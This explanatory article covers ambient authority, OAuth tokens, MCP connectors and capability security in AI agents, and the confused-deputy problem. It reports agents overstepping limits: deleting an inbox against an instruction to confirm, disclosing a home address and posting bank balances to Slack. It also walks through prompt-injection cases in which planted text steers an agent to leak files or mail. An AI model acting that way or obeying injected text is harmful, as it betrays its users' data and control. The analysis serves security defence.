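# Ambient authority in connected AI agents: why access to a whole account widens the damage from prompt injection

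## Connected agents, access tokens and prompt injection

A connected agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act on a person's accounts with other services, such as email, file storage or workplace chat. Connecting an account usually gives the agent access to all of it, and the agent keeps that access from one task to the next, however little each task needs. This is an example of ambient authority, the computer security term for authority that is available to any request. It becomes dangerous when combined with prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text where the agent will read it and the agent follows that text as though its user had written it. The harm depends largely on what the agent can open, change and send.

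### From a request to a tool call

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program and give it a list of tools, which are named operations such as "search files" or "send email", each with a description and the details it requires. The model requests an operation by including a tool call, written in a fixed format, in its output. The program carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces either another call or an answer for the user. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) similarly explains that agents use the same underlying models as older chatbots but run them in a loop, which allows an agent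 to take steps while the user is looking elsewhere.

The common standard for connectors, the software that links AI applications to services, is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. Linking ten applications to twenty services would take 200 connectors if each pair needed its own. MCP reduces the number to thirty, with one server for each service and one client for each application. The AI application, which MCP calls the host, opens a client connection to each server, and the server offers the tools. Google's MCP server for Drive, its file-storage service, has fifteen tools. Some only look things up, for instance by searching files or listing who has permission to open them. Others create, copy, update or trash files.

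Google's setup guide for this server suggests a test request, "Summarize the file Marketing Plan". The application gives the model the request and the descriptions of the Drive tools. The model outputs a call to `search_files` with the file's name as the search term. The client passes this call to Google's server and attaches an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use the account without the password. The server checks the token, runs the search and returns the matches. The application adds them to the model's input, and the model runs again and outputs a call to `read_file_content` for the file that the search found. The server returns the text of the plan, and the model writes the summary on its next run.

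The model chose both calls in response to one sentence from the user. The application normally doesn't pass that sentence on to the Drive server, which receives the name of an operation, its arguments and the token.

### The consent screen and the access token

The token comes from OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that was in wide use long before agents of this kind existed. OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account at another company without telling it the password. The usual example is a photo-printing shop that needs to fetch a customer's pictures from an online album.

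The user clicks "connect" in the agent application, which sends the browser to the service's own sign-in page. The user signs in there, so the password never reaches the application. The service then shows a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions it requests. If the user agrees, the service sends the application a short-lived code. The application sends the code back with its own credentials and receives the access token.

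The permissions on the consent screen correspond to scopes, which are named permissions that the service attaches to the token. For the Drive server, Google has developers enter `drive.readonly`, which allows reading files, and `drive.file`, which allows creating files and editing those that the user has opened with the application. The token can do no more than its scopes allow, and how much of an account they cover varies a good deal from one service to another.

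Google's access tokens expire after an hour, but in practice this does little to restrict an application. The application can also request a refresh token, a second credential that lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again. Google's guide recommends refresh tokens to avoid hourly sign-in prompts. One click on a consent screen can therefore keep an application connected for months, even if the user has forgotten about it.

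The user can revoke access later, which stops further calls but doesn't undo earlier ones. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor whom Grantham-Philips interviewed, says that an agent connected to a credit card account, for example, can take in the entire transaction history within seconds, and the user can't take that information back.

### Prompt injection

OAuth controls which programs can use an account, but not whose instructions they follow. A program that relies on a language model may follow instructions planted in the text it reads, even when the account's owner wouldn't want it to.

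OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as social engineering directed at an AI. A third party puts instructions into the material the model reads. In OpenAI's mildest example, a user asks an agent to research apartments that meet certain criteria. One advertiser's listing includes instructions telling AI models to rank its apartment first, whatever the user prefers. If the attack works, the agent recommends the wrong apartment, and the user may waste an afternoon viewing it.

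Even a very capable model can make this mistake, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of every page or file the agent has opened as one long sequence of text. Special markers show where each part begins and where it came from, but they are part of the same sequence. The model tends to follow the markers because it was trained to, and no separate program enforces them. Databases had a similar weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers dealt with it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Current language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and data.

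Stripping out everything that looks like an instruction wouldn't help much either, since people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user might reasonably ask an agent to "do the things on my to-do list", which turns the contents of a file into instructions. The same line of text can be an instruction in one task and only content in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user meant, and the text alone may not show either.

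Developers train their models to rank the user's instructions above text from elsewhere. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy, and supplements it with automated monitors and requests for confirmation before sensitive steps. Even so, in November 2025 the company called robustness against prompt injection "a hard, open problem". It had not yet seen attackers use the technique on a significant scale, but it expected them to put serious effort into it. Google warns users of the Drive server that hidden instructions in a document from an unverified source can let an attacker "modify, steal, or delete your data".

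In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. One of them is from an attacker, and its text misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The technique is the same as in the apartment listing, but here the agent has access to a mailbox it can search and a way to send out what it finds. OpenAI also warns that telling an agent to go through the mail and do whatever is needed makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model than a specific request would.

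### Least privilege

Computer security's standard answer to programs that may go wrong is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They compared the principle to the military rule of need-to-know.

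The principle is useful because nobody has to predict which program will fail, or how. Applied to agents, it limits what a misled agent can do, however often attacks succeed. OpenAI similarly advises users to give an agent only the sensitive data and credentials its task requires, where possible. For example, someone researching a holiday with the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can run it in a logged-out mode, because comparing destinations doesn't require access to their accounts.

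An administrator in 1975 could work out in advance which files a payroll program needed, because the program had one job. This is harder for an assistant with connected accounts, because its job changes with every request. The user typically grants access once, when connecting the account, before anyone knows what the requests will be, so the easiest choice is to grant whatever might be useful later.

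### Personal agents in late 2026

Many people now face that choice. By 21 October 2026, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), though some of them will have connected very little to it. OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, were at first available to individuals only on a plan costing $100 a month. On 2 December the company extended them to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user gives them access to. They are on by default for companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

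Broad access is a large part of what makes these products useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. An agent can only notice this unprompted if it already has access to the receipts. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that both the help and the risk depend on which keys the user hands over. An agent that reads an inbox also reads messages from the user's friends and relatives, who never agreed to it.

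Standing access can cause trouble even without an attacker. Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse accepted a stranger's offer and gave him Robb's home address when he asked for it. Within a day the man was outside the house, late at night, and Muse sent him a message from Robb's account saying that Robb was there. Robb traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that the agent would check with him first.

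Some specialists would rather do without agents' help for now. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, published in October 2026, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love to hand over some of his administrative work but refuses to give Muse, Dots or their commercial rivals access to his email, banking details or health records. He argues that outsiders could exploit the agents or that the agents could exceed their users' instructions, and he thinks the companies rushed them to market without sufficient security. He advises consumers to be discreet about what they share. This advice is sound, but anyone who follows it strictly gives up most of what the products are for, because an agent can't answer email it has no access to.

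### Ana's assistant

Ana, the hypothetical owner of a translation firm, has connected an AI assistant to the firm's accounts to save time on office work. The assistant has access to the whole of each account: a drive of 12,000 files, a mailbox of 40,000 messages, a calendar, and the chat workspace she shares with her translators. She clicked through a consent screen for each connection some months ago and has not thought about it since.

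Other people write much of the text in these accounts. Clients send documents for translation, translators post questions in the chat, and anyone who knows the firm's address can write to it.

Ana asks the assistant to summarise three contracts she keeps in the drive. The assistant begins with a search, as in Google's example.

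## What ambient authority is

When Ana's assistant opens one of the three contracts, the drive's server allows the call because the attached token belongs to an application that may read Ana's files. The server would also allow a call for any of the other 11,997 files. This is ambient authority, in which a program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the request because of the program's identity or where it runs. The right to open a file comes from the program's surroundings, not from the file's name, which anyone can write down.

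*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The "user" here is the program making the request, not the person at the keyboard. The paper compares ambient authority to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone recognised as entitled to enter. People never choose which of their permissions to use, so they can't reserve one for a particular purpose.

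### Opening a file by name

When a program on a Unix system such as Linux or macOS needs to read `contract.txt`, it gives the file's name to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and asks to open the file for reading. The kernel finds the file, notes which user account the program runs under and checks whether the file's permissions allow that account to read it. These permissions are a compressed form of an access control list, which is a list attached to an object that states who may do what with it. Heiser (2025), in *Object Capabilities*, writes the general check as a function with three inputs: the requester's identity, the kind of access and the list. None of these inputs includes the reason for the request, so the kernel gives the same answer whether the program took the file name from its owner's typed command or from a stranger's message.

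If the check succeeds, the kernel gives the program a file descriptor, or handle. This is a small number, such as 3, that points to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for that program. The entry records which file is open and whether the program may read it, write to it or both. The program then reads the file by giving the kernel this number instead of the file's name.

Now suppose another program opens the contract and passes the descriptor to this one. The receiving program can read the contract even if its own account isn't allowed to open it. It can't make up a descriptor for another file, because a descriptor is a number that refers to an entry in the program's own table, and only the kernel can write entries there.

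The descriptor both identifies the file and carries the right to read it, which makes it very nearly a capability in the strict sense. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), describes such a reference as "indivisibly combining" the designation of an object (which one is meant), the permission to access it and the means of doing so. Norm Hardy, who worked on the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, put the same idea as "don't separate designation from authority". The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) praises the phrase but describes it as mainly helpful to people who already understand it.

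Miller shows the practical difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program `cp` two file names. Since `cp` has to open the files itself, it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) opens both files and passes their descriptors to `cat`, so `cat` only needs permission to read the first file and write to the second.

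But on an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with the user's full authority. Giving a program a capability doesn't remove the ambient authority it already has.

### Capsicum

Capsicum, an extension to the Unix-like system FreeBSD, can take away a program's ambient authority. *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes how a program starts normally, opens what it needs and then calls the function `cap_enter`. From then on, the kernel denies it access to global namespaces, the system-wide sets of names such as file paths and process numbers. The program can use only the descriptors it already holds and any that other programs later pass to it. It can't reverse the change, and any program it starts inherits the restriction.

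A restricted program can still open files by name inside a directory for which it holds a descriptor. If descriptor 4 refers to the directory `/lib`, the program can open `libc.so.7` relative to it. A request for `../etc/passwd` fails because that path leads outside the directory. Capsicum can also narrow what a descriptor permits, using about 60 separate rights. This matters because a program with an ordinary read-only Unix descriptor can still try to change the file's permission settings.

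Watson and colleagues tried this on `tcpdump`, a tool that displays network traffic and has a long history of security holes. It opens its source of network data and then processes packets in a loop, so they could put it in capability mode by adding two lines just before the loop. An attacker who took over the program with a malformed packet could then no longer open the user's files. The program could still read what the user typed in the terminal until the researchers restricted its terminal descriptor. It also could no longer look up internet names, because the lookup code didn't try to open a configuration file until it first needed it, after the restriction had taken effect. They fixed this by passing lookups to a separate local service.

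Other programs took more work. The compression tool `gzip` needed 409 extra lines, about 16% more code, and each run took about 2.4 milliseconds longer. Watson and colleagues say the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches is the difficulty of restructuring programs. FreeBSD has nevertheless included Capsicum since version 9.0, and its current manual page, *CAPSICUM(4)*, describes essentially the same design. Capsicum suits programs like `tcpdump` particularly well because they can open almost everything they need before they read anything an outsider wrote.

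### Excess privilege, escalation and impersonation

Excess privilege means having more authority than a task requires. Miller's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score. On a conventional system it can also delete the user's files and search their email. Ambient authority concerns how a program comes to use its authority, not how much it has. The two usually occur together, because a program that opens things by name needs permission for everything it might have to name, but either can occur alone.

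Privilege escalation means obtaining power that the rules were meant to deny. An outsider who influences a program with ambient authority may gain such power, even though the program's own rights stay the same. Miller separates permission, which is a direct right to use an object, from authority, which includes effects a person can bring about through others. In his example, Bob can't write to the system's password file, but Alice can, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority over the file without permission. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, accordingly classifies attacks that mislead a program with legitimate authority as privilege escalation.

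Impersonation is a different problem, in which the system is wrong about who is making a request, for instance because someone stole a password. With ambient authority, the system can identify the program correctly and still carry out a request the program's owner never wanted, so stronger sign-in checks don't help.

### Access lists against capabilities

Security researchers have long argued over whether access lists can do everything that capabilities can. The argument that they can starts with a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access list is one column and a program's set of capabilities is one row, so the two appear to hold the same information.

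Miller and colleagues reply that this is true only of a snapshot. An access list is stored with the object, so a program has to find the object by a separate name, and that name carries no right. The list also needs stable names for everyone on it. Running programs come and go, so in practice the lists name user accounts, and every program a person starts gets the same access. This suited systems whose main job was to protect users from each other. Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, points out that people now often want finer control, such as sharing a single contact or letting someone manage a single calendar.

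Storing rights by row doesn't remove ambient authority either. If the system searches a program's list for any right that fits the request, the program still hasn't selected one. Authority is ambient unless the program has to present a particular capability.

Rajani and colleagues proved that access control and capabilities are not equivalent, at least when capabilities always carry the right to use what they designate. They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules, one for each system. Both prevented code from writing where it had no right to. But the access-control rules check a program when it writes, while the capability rules check it as soon as it obtains a reference that would let it write. Access control therefore lets a program hold a reference it can't use and pass it on, and the capability rules stop that program.

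The best argument for access lists is that they are easier to administer. An owner can read a file's list to see who can open it, and can end someone's access by deleting a line. Capabilities are spread among their holders, so it is harder to find out who can open a file. Lopriore, in *Access control lists in password capability environments*, attaches an access list to each object partly to make privileges easier to review and revoke.

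Capability systems can revoke access. Alice can give Bob a forwarder, a small object that passes his requests to the real object, and keep a switch that turns it off. Turning it off also cuts off anyone Bob has passed the forwarder to. According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, earlier "proofs" that capabilities couldn't support revocation left this out because they covered only the arrangement of permissions. But Alice has to set up the forwarder before she shares anything, and it doesn't by itself show her who is using it.

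One critic in a cryptography mailing-list thread titled *Capability Myths Demolished* also complains that the 2003 paper picks examples where capabilities do well, and says that reversed versions of some of them would favour access lists.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop only some confused deputy attacks, even though resisting these attacks is supposed to be their strength. They work when the attacker has to designate the target explicitly, but can fail when the attacker designates it implicitly, for example by influencing which of its own capabilities the program uses. Restricting programs to close this gap makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A contributor to *Confused deputy*, an online discussion among capability developers, concedes that many normal programs couldn't use capabilities for all designation, though he expects most of them to be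 safe anyway. Watson and colleagues write that mandatory access control, in which administrators impose fixed rules on the flow of information, can also resist these attacks. However, they find it too inflexible for a browser that needs a new sandbox for every site.

The capability side is right on the most important point here, that a check based only on a program's identity can't distinguish between two purposes of the same program, however carefully someone maintains the list. Access lists remain better for seeing and managing who has access across an organisation. In practice, systems usually combine the two, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975. Unix, for example, checks an access list when a program opens a file and then gives the program a descriptor, which acts as a capability.

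### Four test cases

An agent application's authority can be narrow and still be ambient. If the application attaches an access token for one folder to every call, the agent can't use that token to reach the rest of the drive. Within the folder, however, the agent only needs to name a file for the call to succeed, no matter who suggested the name.

A capability to a whole drive is broad but not ambient, provided the program has to present it for each operation. A program that also holds a customer's capability to a single file can keep the two apart and use each for its proper purpose. But the program is still unsafe if it takes a file name from a stranger's message and looks it up through the drive capability, because the stranger has then chosen the file. The same can happen on a smaller scale with Capsicum's directory descriptors.

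These two cases are more alike than they first appear. The folder token is also a credential that software presents, but the application attaches it automatically, and the model chooses only the file. Authority can therefore be ambient for one part of a system and not for another. The useful test is whether the part that decides what to request must also select the authority for it.

When a user drags a file into a chat, that one action both selects the file and gives it to the agent, so the agent uses no ambient authority in this step. Watson and colleagues suggest using drag-and-drop and file dialogues this way, so that users grant access as they work. If the chat application uploads a copy, the agent gets the contents but no right to the original. An agent that is also connected to the user's drive keeps its ambient authority over everything else there.

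A browser signed in to a bank is a clear case of ambient authority. After sign-in, the bank gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. If the browser attaches the cookie regardless of which site triggered a request, a page on another site can make the browser submit a transfer, and the bank will treat it as the customer's. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. Close's *ACLs don't* traces it to a flaw in access lists, which can't decide correctly when more than two parties are involved because information the decision needs is lost as messages pass between them. Here the parties are the customer, the bank and the other site. A common defence is for the bank to put an unpredictable value in its own transfer form and reject any transfer that arrives without it, even if the cookie is attached. The other site can't read that value,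 so it can't include it in a forged request.

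## How connecting an account gives an agent ambient authority

An agent application attaches its access token to every call it sends to the service, much as a browser attaches a bank's cookie to every request it sends to the bank. A connected account therefore gives the agent ambient authority over everything the token covers.

### The path of a token

Before Ana could reach a consent screen for Google Drive, someone had to register the assistant's application with Google, which gives each application an ID and a secret to identify itself with. The company behind an agent can do this for all its customers, or users can do it themselves. Google has a setup page for personal use that creates the registration and turns on the Drive server. Whoever registers the application must mark it as an AI agent, or the Drive server will reject requests that rely on a user's consent. Google can therefore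 tell an agent's requests from those of ordinary software.

When Ana agreed to the connection, the application received its access token and refresh token. The connector needs both for later calls, so it has to store them, either on the user's computer or on a company's servers. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company, uses the second approach. According to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the tokens stay on servers run by Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and the agent calls tools without receiving the tokens.

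Keeping tokens away from the model is sensible because nobody can then trick it into revealing them. But the connector adds the token to any call the model requests, so an attacker who misleads it can still use the account through the model.

Suppose the assistant reads one of Ana's contracts because she asked for a summary, then reads a file called `Salaries 2026` because a client's document contained a planted instruction to do so. Both times, the Drive server receives the operation `read_file_content`, a file identifier and a token for Ana's account. It checks that the token is valid, that its scopes cover reading, that Ana may read the file and that Google allows AI agents to use it. Both requests pass these checks, and nothing in either request shows which one serves Ana's task.

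An application could also forward Ana's original sentence. The server would then have to work out which files "summarise my three contracts" requires, which is much harder than checking whether Ana may open a file. None of the access rules that Google lists for the Drive server is based on which files a task requires.

### Connectors that hold a second token

Google runs the Drive server itself, so Ana's token goes straight to the company that stores her files. With many connectors, another company runs the server between the agent application and the service. The application presents one token to the connector, and the connector presents a second token to the service. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they tested in detail (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). The connector's operator also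 has standing access to the user's account, and the service is one step further from the user's request.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw in how they handled sign-in, and many of the 325 flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. The proportions may be different elsewhere, because the sample included only servers that let new applications register automatically, and the researchers excluded hundreds that failed to run or were behind strict company access controls.

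Zhou and colleagues started with search engines that index machines on the internet and found 7,973 working MCP servers. About 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed key or token. The other 3,233, or 41%, let anyone who could reach them call their tools. Most of the unprotected servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the figure sounds worse than it is. But one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. A server like this uses its own access to the records for every caller, so anyone who can connect to it needs no further authority.

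The study measured who can connect to these servers but didn't examine how much of each account their tokens cover.

### What the Drive server checks

Google writes that agents using the Drive server "inherit the same permissions" as the user. The server requires only that Ana have at least reader access to a file, so her assistant can read files that clients and translators have shared with her as well as those she created. One of the fifteen tools, `list_shared_drives`, helps an agent find drives that belong to a whole team. Another, `request_access`, lets it request access to a file the user can't yet open. If the owner agrees, both Ana and her assistant gain access to that file.

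Still, an agent can open slightly less than its user can. Google's *Drive MCP file eligibility* lists the conditions a file has to meet. If an owner or administrator has used information rights management to stop viewers from downloading, copying or printing a file, AI agents can't use it at all. They also can't use files that are in the trash, that Google has marked as spam or malware, or that the organisation has encrypted so that Google can't read their contents. Each file has to pass these checks separately, even if the agent has access to the folder it is in.

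Organisations can also make access depend on circumstances, such as which device someone is using. If such a rule applies but the information it needs is missing, as can happen when an agent works in the background, the server refuses access to the file. Many organisations also have data loss prevention rules, which look for sensitive material such as credit card numbers. These rules keep an agent out only if they apply rights management to the file, not if they merely warn people about its contents.

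If an agent tries to read a file that isn't eligible, the server returns an error. A search leaves the file out of the results, so Ana may see a file in her browser that her assistant can't find.

These rules are useful for files that no agent should ever open, such as payroll or medical records. But they all depend on the user, the file or the circumstances of the connection, not the task. If Ana leaves the payroll file open to her assistant for a monthly task, the assistant can open it on any day.

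Google does have one check that can take the task into account. Its servers can ask the user for approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, sharing or trashing a file, or accessing shared data. The user can then judge whether the action serves their purpose, which the server can't do. Google's examples don't include reading a user's own unshared files, so Ana's assistant could probably open `Salaries 2026` without asking her. Administrators can also log what agents do, which helps them trace a leak afterwards.

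### Five sources of standing access

OAuth tokens are only one way for an agent to get lasting access to an account. The table compares them with four others.

| Source of access | Account behind each request | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | The user's, within the token's scopes | The user or an administrator revokes it |
| Signed-in browser session | The user's, with whatever the website offers | The session expires or the user clears the site's data |
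| Creator's credentials | The creator's, whoever is asking | The creator disconnects the account |
| Shared service account | Usually the organisation's, for everyone | An administrator disables it or changes its permissions |
| Credentials in a cloud environment | Whichever account they belong to | Someone removes or replaces them |

ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, can stay signed in to a user's accounts. At a login page, a separate AI model first checks for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a secure form, which sends it directly to the remote browser without showing it to the model. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the sign-in remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. Dots have also been able to sign in with a user's saved passwords since 2 December, according to Xcelcor's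 *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in afterwards. Each website sets its own expiry time, which may be minutes for a bank and months for a shop.

A signed-in session often gives an agent more access than a token would, because a session has no scopes and the agent can do more or less anything the user can do on the site. OpenAI warns, for instance, that such an agent can share files and change account settings. To reduce the risk, the cloud browser asks the user by default before it visits a new website, and again before actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. It also keeps its sessions separate from those in the user's own browser, so the user at least decides on each sign-in separately. OpenAI's Chrome plugin doesn't have this separation. It lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular browser, including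 on sites where, as OpenAI puts it, "you're already signed in".

Sessions can also give an agent access to a service after an administrator has blocked another means of access. If a company blocks the Slack app for Grok Bot, the agent can still use Slack through its website. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can block that as well. Connecting an email account also makes further sign-ins easier, because Grok Bot can read the one-time codes that some websites send by email.

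When an agent uses its creator's credentials, it handles other people's requests with the creator's access. Suppose Ana builds an assistant to answer her translators' questions about deadlines and connects it to her own drive. A translator who asks it what a colleague earns may get an answer from a file that the translator doesn't have permission to open. The drive checks only Ana's permissions because it receives only her token. Grok Bot avoids one version of this problem because sharing a bot through a public link passes on its instructions and skills, but not the logins of the person sharing it.

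A service account belongs to a program or an organisation and often serves many people. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps all of a company's developers and uses one set of company credentials to reach source code and internal services. A developer who has no access to a project can ask the agent for that project's code, and so can an attacker who takes over any developer's account.

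Google supports a different arrangement, in which an administrator lets a service account act on behalf of individual users. The server can then apply the permissions of whichever user the program names. But the program has access to the accounts of everyone it can act for, so naming the wrong user could expose another person's files.

Agents in data centres may get access without anyone connecting an account. Software there often gets its passwords and keys from environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to programs when they start. If a coding agent can run commands there, those commands can use the passwords and keys too. Goel treats this as a separate problem from giving an agent too many tools, because the authority comes from where the agent runs. The agent may also be able to start an automated build process that has more access than the agent does, such as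 credentials for the company's live systems.

Goel tested this with an agent built on GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The agent could read and write files, run commands, send web requests and start a build process. Without protections, it accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs of one scenario. In four of ten runs of another scenario, it did more than the task required, such as running commands when ordinary file operations would have been enough.

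These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use, since Goel designed each scenario to bring out a particular problem and ran it only ten times. The 100% result is also due in large part to the operating system, which automatically passes the variables to any command the agent runs. The 40% result depends more on the model's choices, and suggests that an agent will sometimes use extra authority just because it is available, even without an attack.

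### Why broad grants are the default

A grant can only be as narrow as the scopes a service offers. Ana needed three contracts, but `drive.readonly` covers all 12,000 files, because it limits the application to reading without limiting which files it can read. (Google's `drive.file` scope does grant access file by file.) *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) describes a person who asks an agent to book a holiday. The agent only needs to know which dates are free, but it gets access to the whole calendar, including medical appointments. It also passes on a payment token that stays valid for hours or days, which someone could use for further payments. The example is invented, and the paper is about a system that lets agents pass work to each other, but the calendar problem arises for any agent if the service offers no narrower permission.

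Finer scopes would help less with an agent that has ongoing responsibilities, because its user can't say in advance what it will need. For example, OpenAI advertises that Dots can catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill. To do this, an agent needs access to at least all the bills, which in an ordinary mailbox usually means access to all the mail.

Asking for permission each time also has drawbacks. If Ana gave her assistant thirty tasks a day and each involved two accounts, she would face sixty consent screens a day. Louck and colleagues warn of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them without proper attention. A strict system could then grant the same broad access. The researchers suggest letting one approval cover a series of related payments, such as a flight, a hotel and a taxi.

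If an agent application has its own confirmation prompts, Google recommends setting them to "Always allow" for Google's servers, so that users don't have to approve the same action twice. This is reasonable as long as Google's prompts cover every action the user wants to be asked about.

Developers have other reasons to request broad access. Users complain when an agent fails at a task because its application requested too little access, but nobody notices excess access until something goes wrong. Shared access can also be a selling point. When xAI launched Grok Bot in August 2026, it promoted the cloud computer that a user's bots share as a way to keep jobs from stalling.

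Agent products have permission settings, which users can easily mistake for limits on the token. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings determine when ChatGPT can read from or act in a connected account, but don't change the access the user granted at the other service. If Ana tells the application to ask before it reads her mail, its token still gives it access to all of her mail, so the setting protects her only as long as the application enforces it.

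An instruction to the model is weaker still. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an AI assistant called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. In February 2026 it started mass-deleting messages from her inbox anyway, as Krebs on Security (2026) reports. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction had not removed the assistant's permission to delete her mail.

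### Shane Mac's bank balances

In October 2026 Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, wrote that his AI agent, a Grok Bot, had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack. The message appeared under his own name in a channel for the company's executives. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* that the message was a "monthly financial audit" that listed his expenses in detail, including card payments and septic tank drains for a home gym he was building. When Mac confronted the bot, it replied that it was at fault and would delete the post if it was still up.

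Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak, which involved no attacker, to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. All bots on a Grok Bot account share the same browser sessions, files and command-line credentials, and can use every app the user connects. A deleted bot's sign-ins can stay on the computer, where the other bots can use them. Cursor warns that the bots' separate screens are "not security boundaries" and tells users not to store a credential there unless all their bots should be able to use it.

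Cursor also advises users to create a separate bot for work that needs its own tools or approval rules, and suggests "Expense Manager" as one possible job. But separate bots still share access to the user's connected accounts, so if the user has connected Slack for another bot, the expense bot can use Slack too. A user could easily assume that the expense bot has access only to the expense accounts.

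Neither the bank nor Slack had any reason to refuse the agent's requests, because Mac was allowed to see his own balance and to post in the executives' channel. Each service could check only its own half of what the agent was doing.

A human assistant with both logins could have made the same mistake. Separate connections would have limited the consequences, though they wouldn't have made the bot more careful. A bot that could read the bank account but not post to Slack could still have written the audit, but it couldn't have sent it to Mac's colleagues.

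OpenAI gives each dot its own computer, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). This keeps one dot's sessions and files apart from another's. But employees with a company account can create only one personal dot each, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. An employee who connects both a bank account and Slack to that dot still gives one agent access to both.

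## How injected text uses the agent's authority: the confused deputy

Shane Mac's bot had access to his bank balance and his Slack account, and it posted the balance in Slack by mistake, with no attacker involved. An outsider who wanted the same result wouldn't need Mac's password or tokens, only a way to get the bot to make the same calls. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority misleads the program into using it.

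### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so the compiler recorded them in a second file, `(SYSX)STAT`, whose name was fixed in its code. So that it could write there, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

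The company's billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`, were in the same directory. A customer learned the file's name and specified it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write customers' output to SYSX, but some people had proper access to SYSX and might want their output there. It could refuse the name `(SYSX)BILL`, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared in the directory. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added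 the license for a different purpose.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the license. It was meant to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and the license for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them. This would have stopped the attack, because the customer's own authority didn't cover the billing file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

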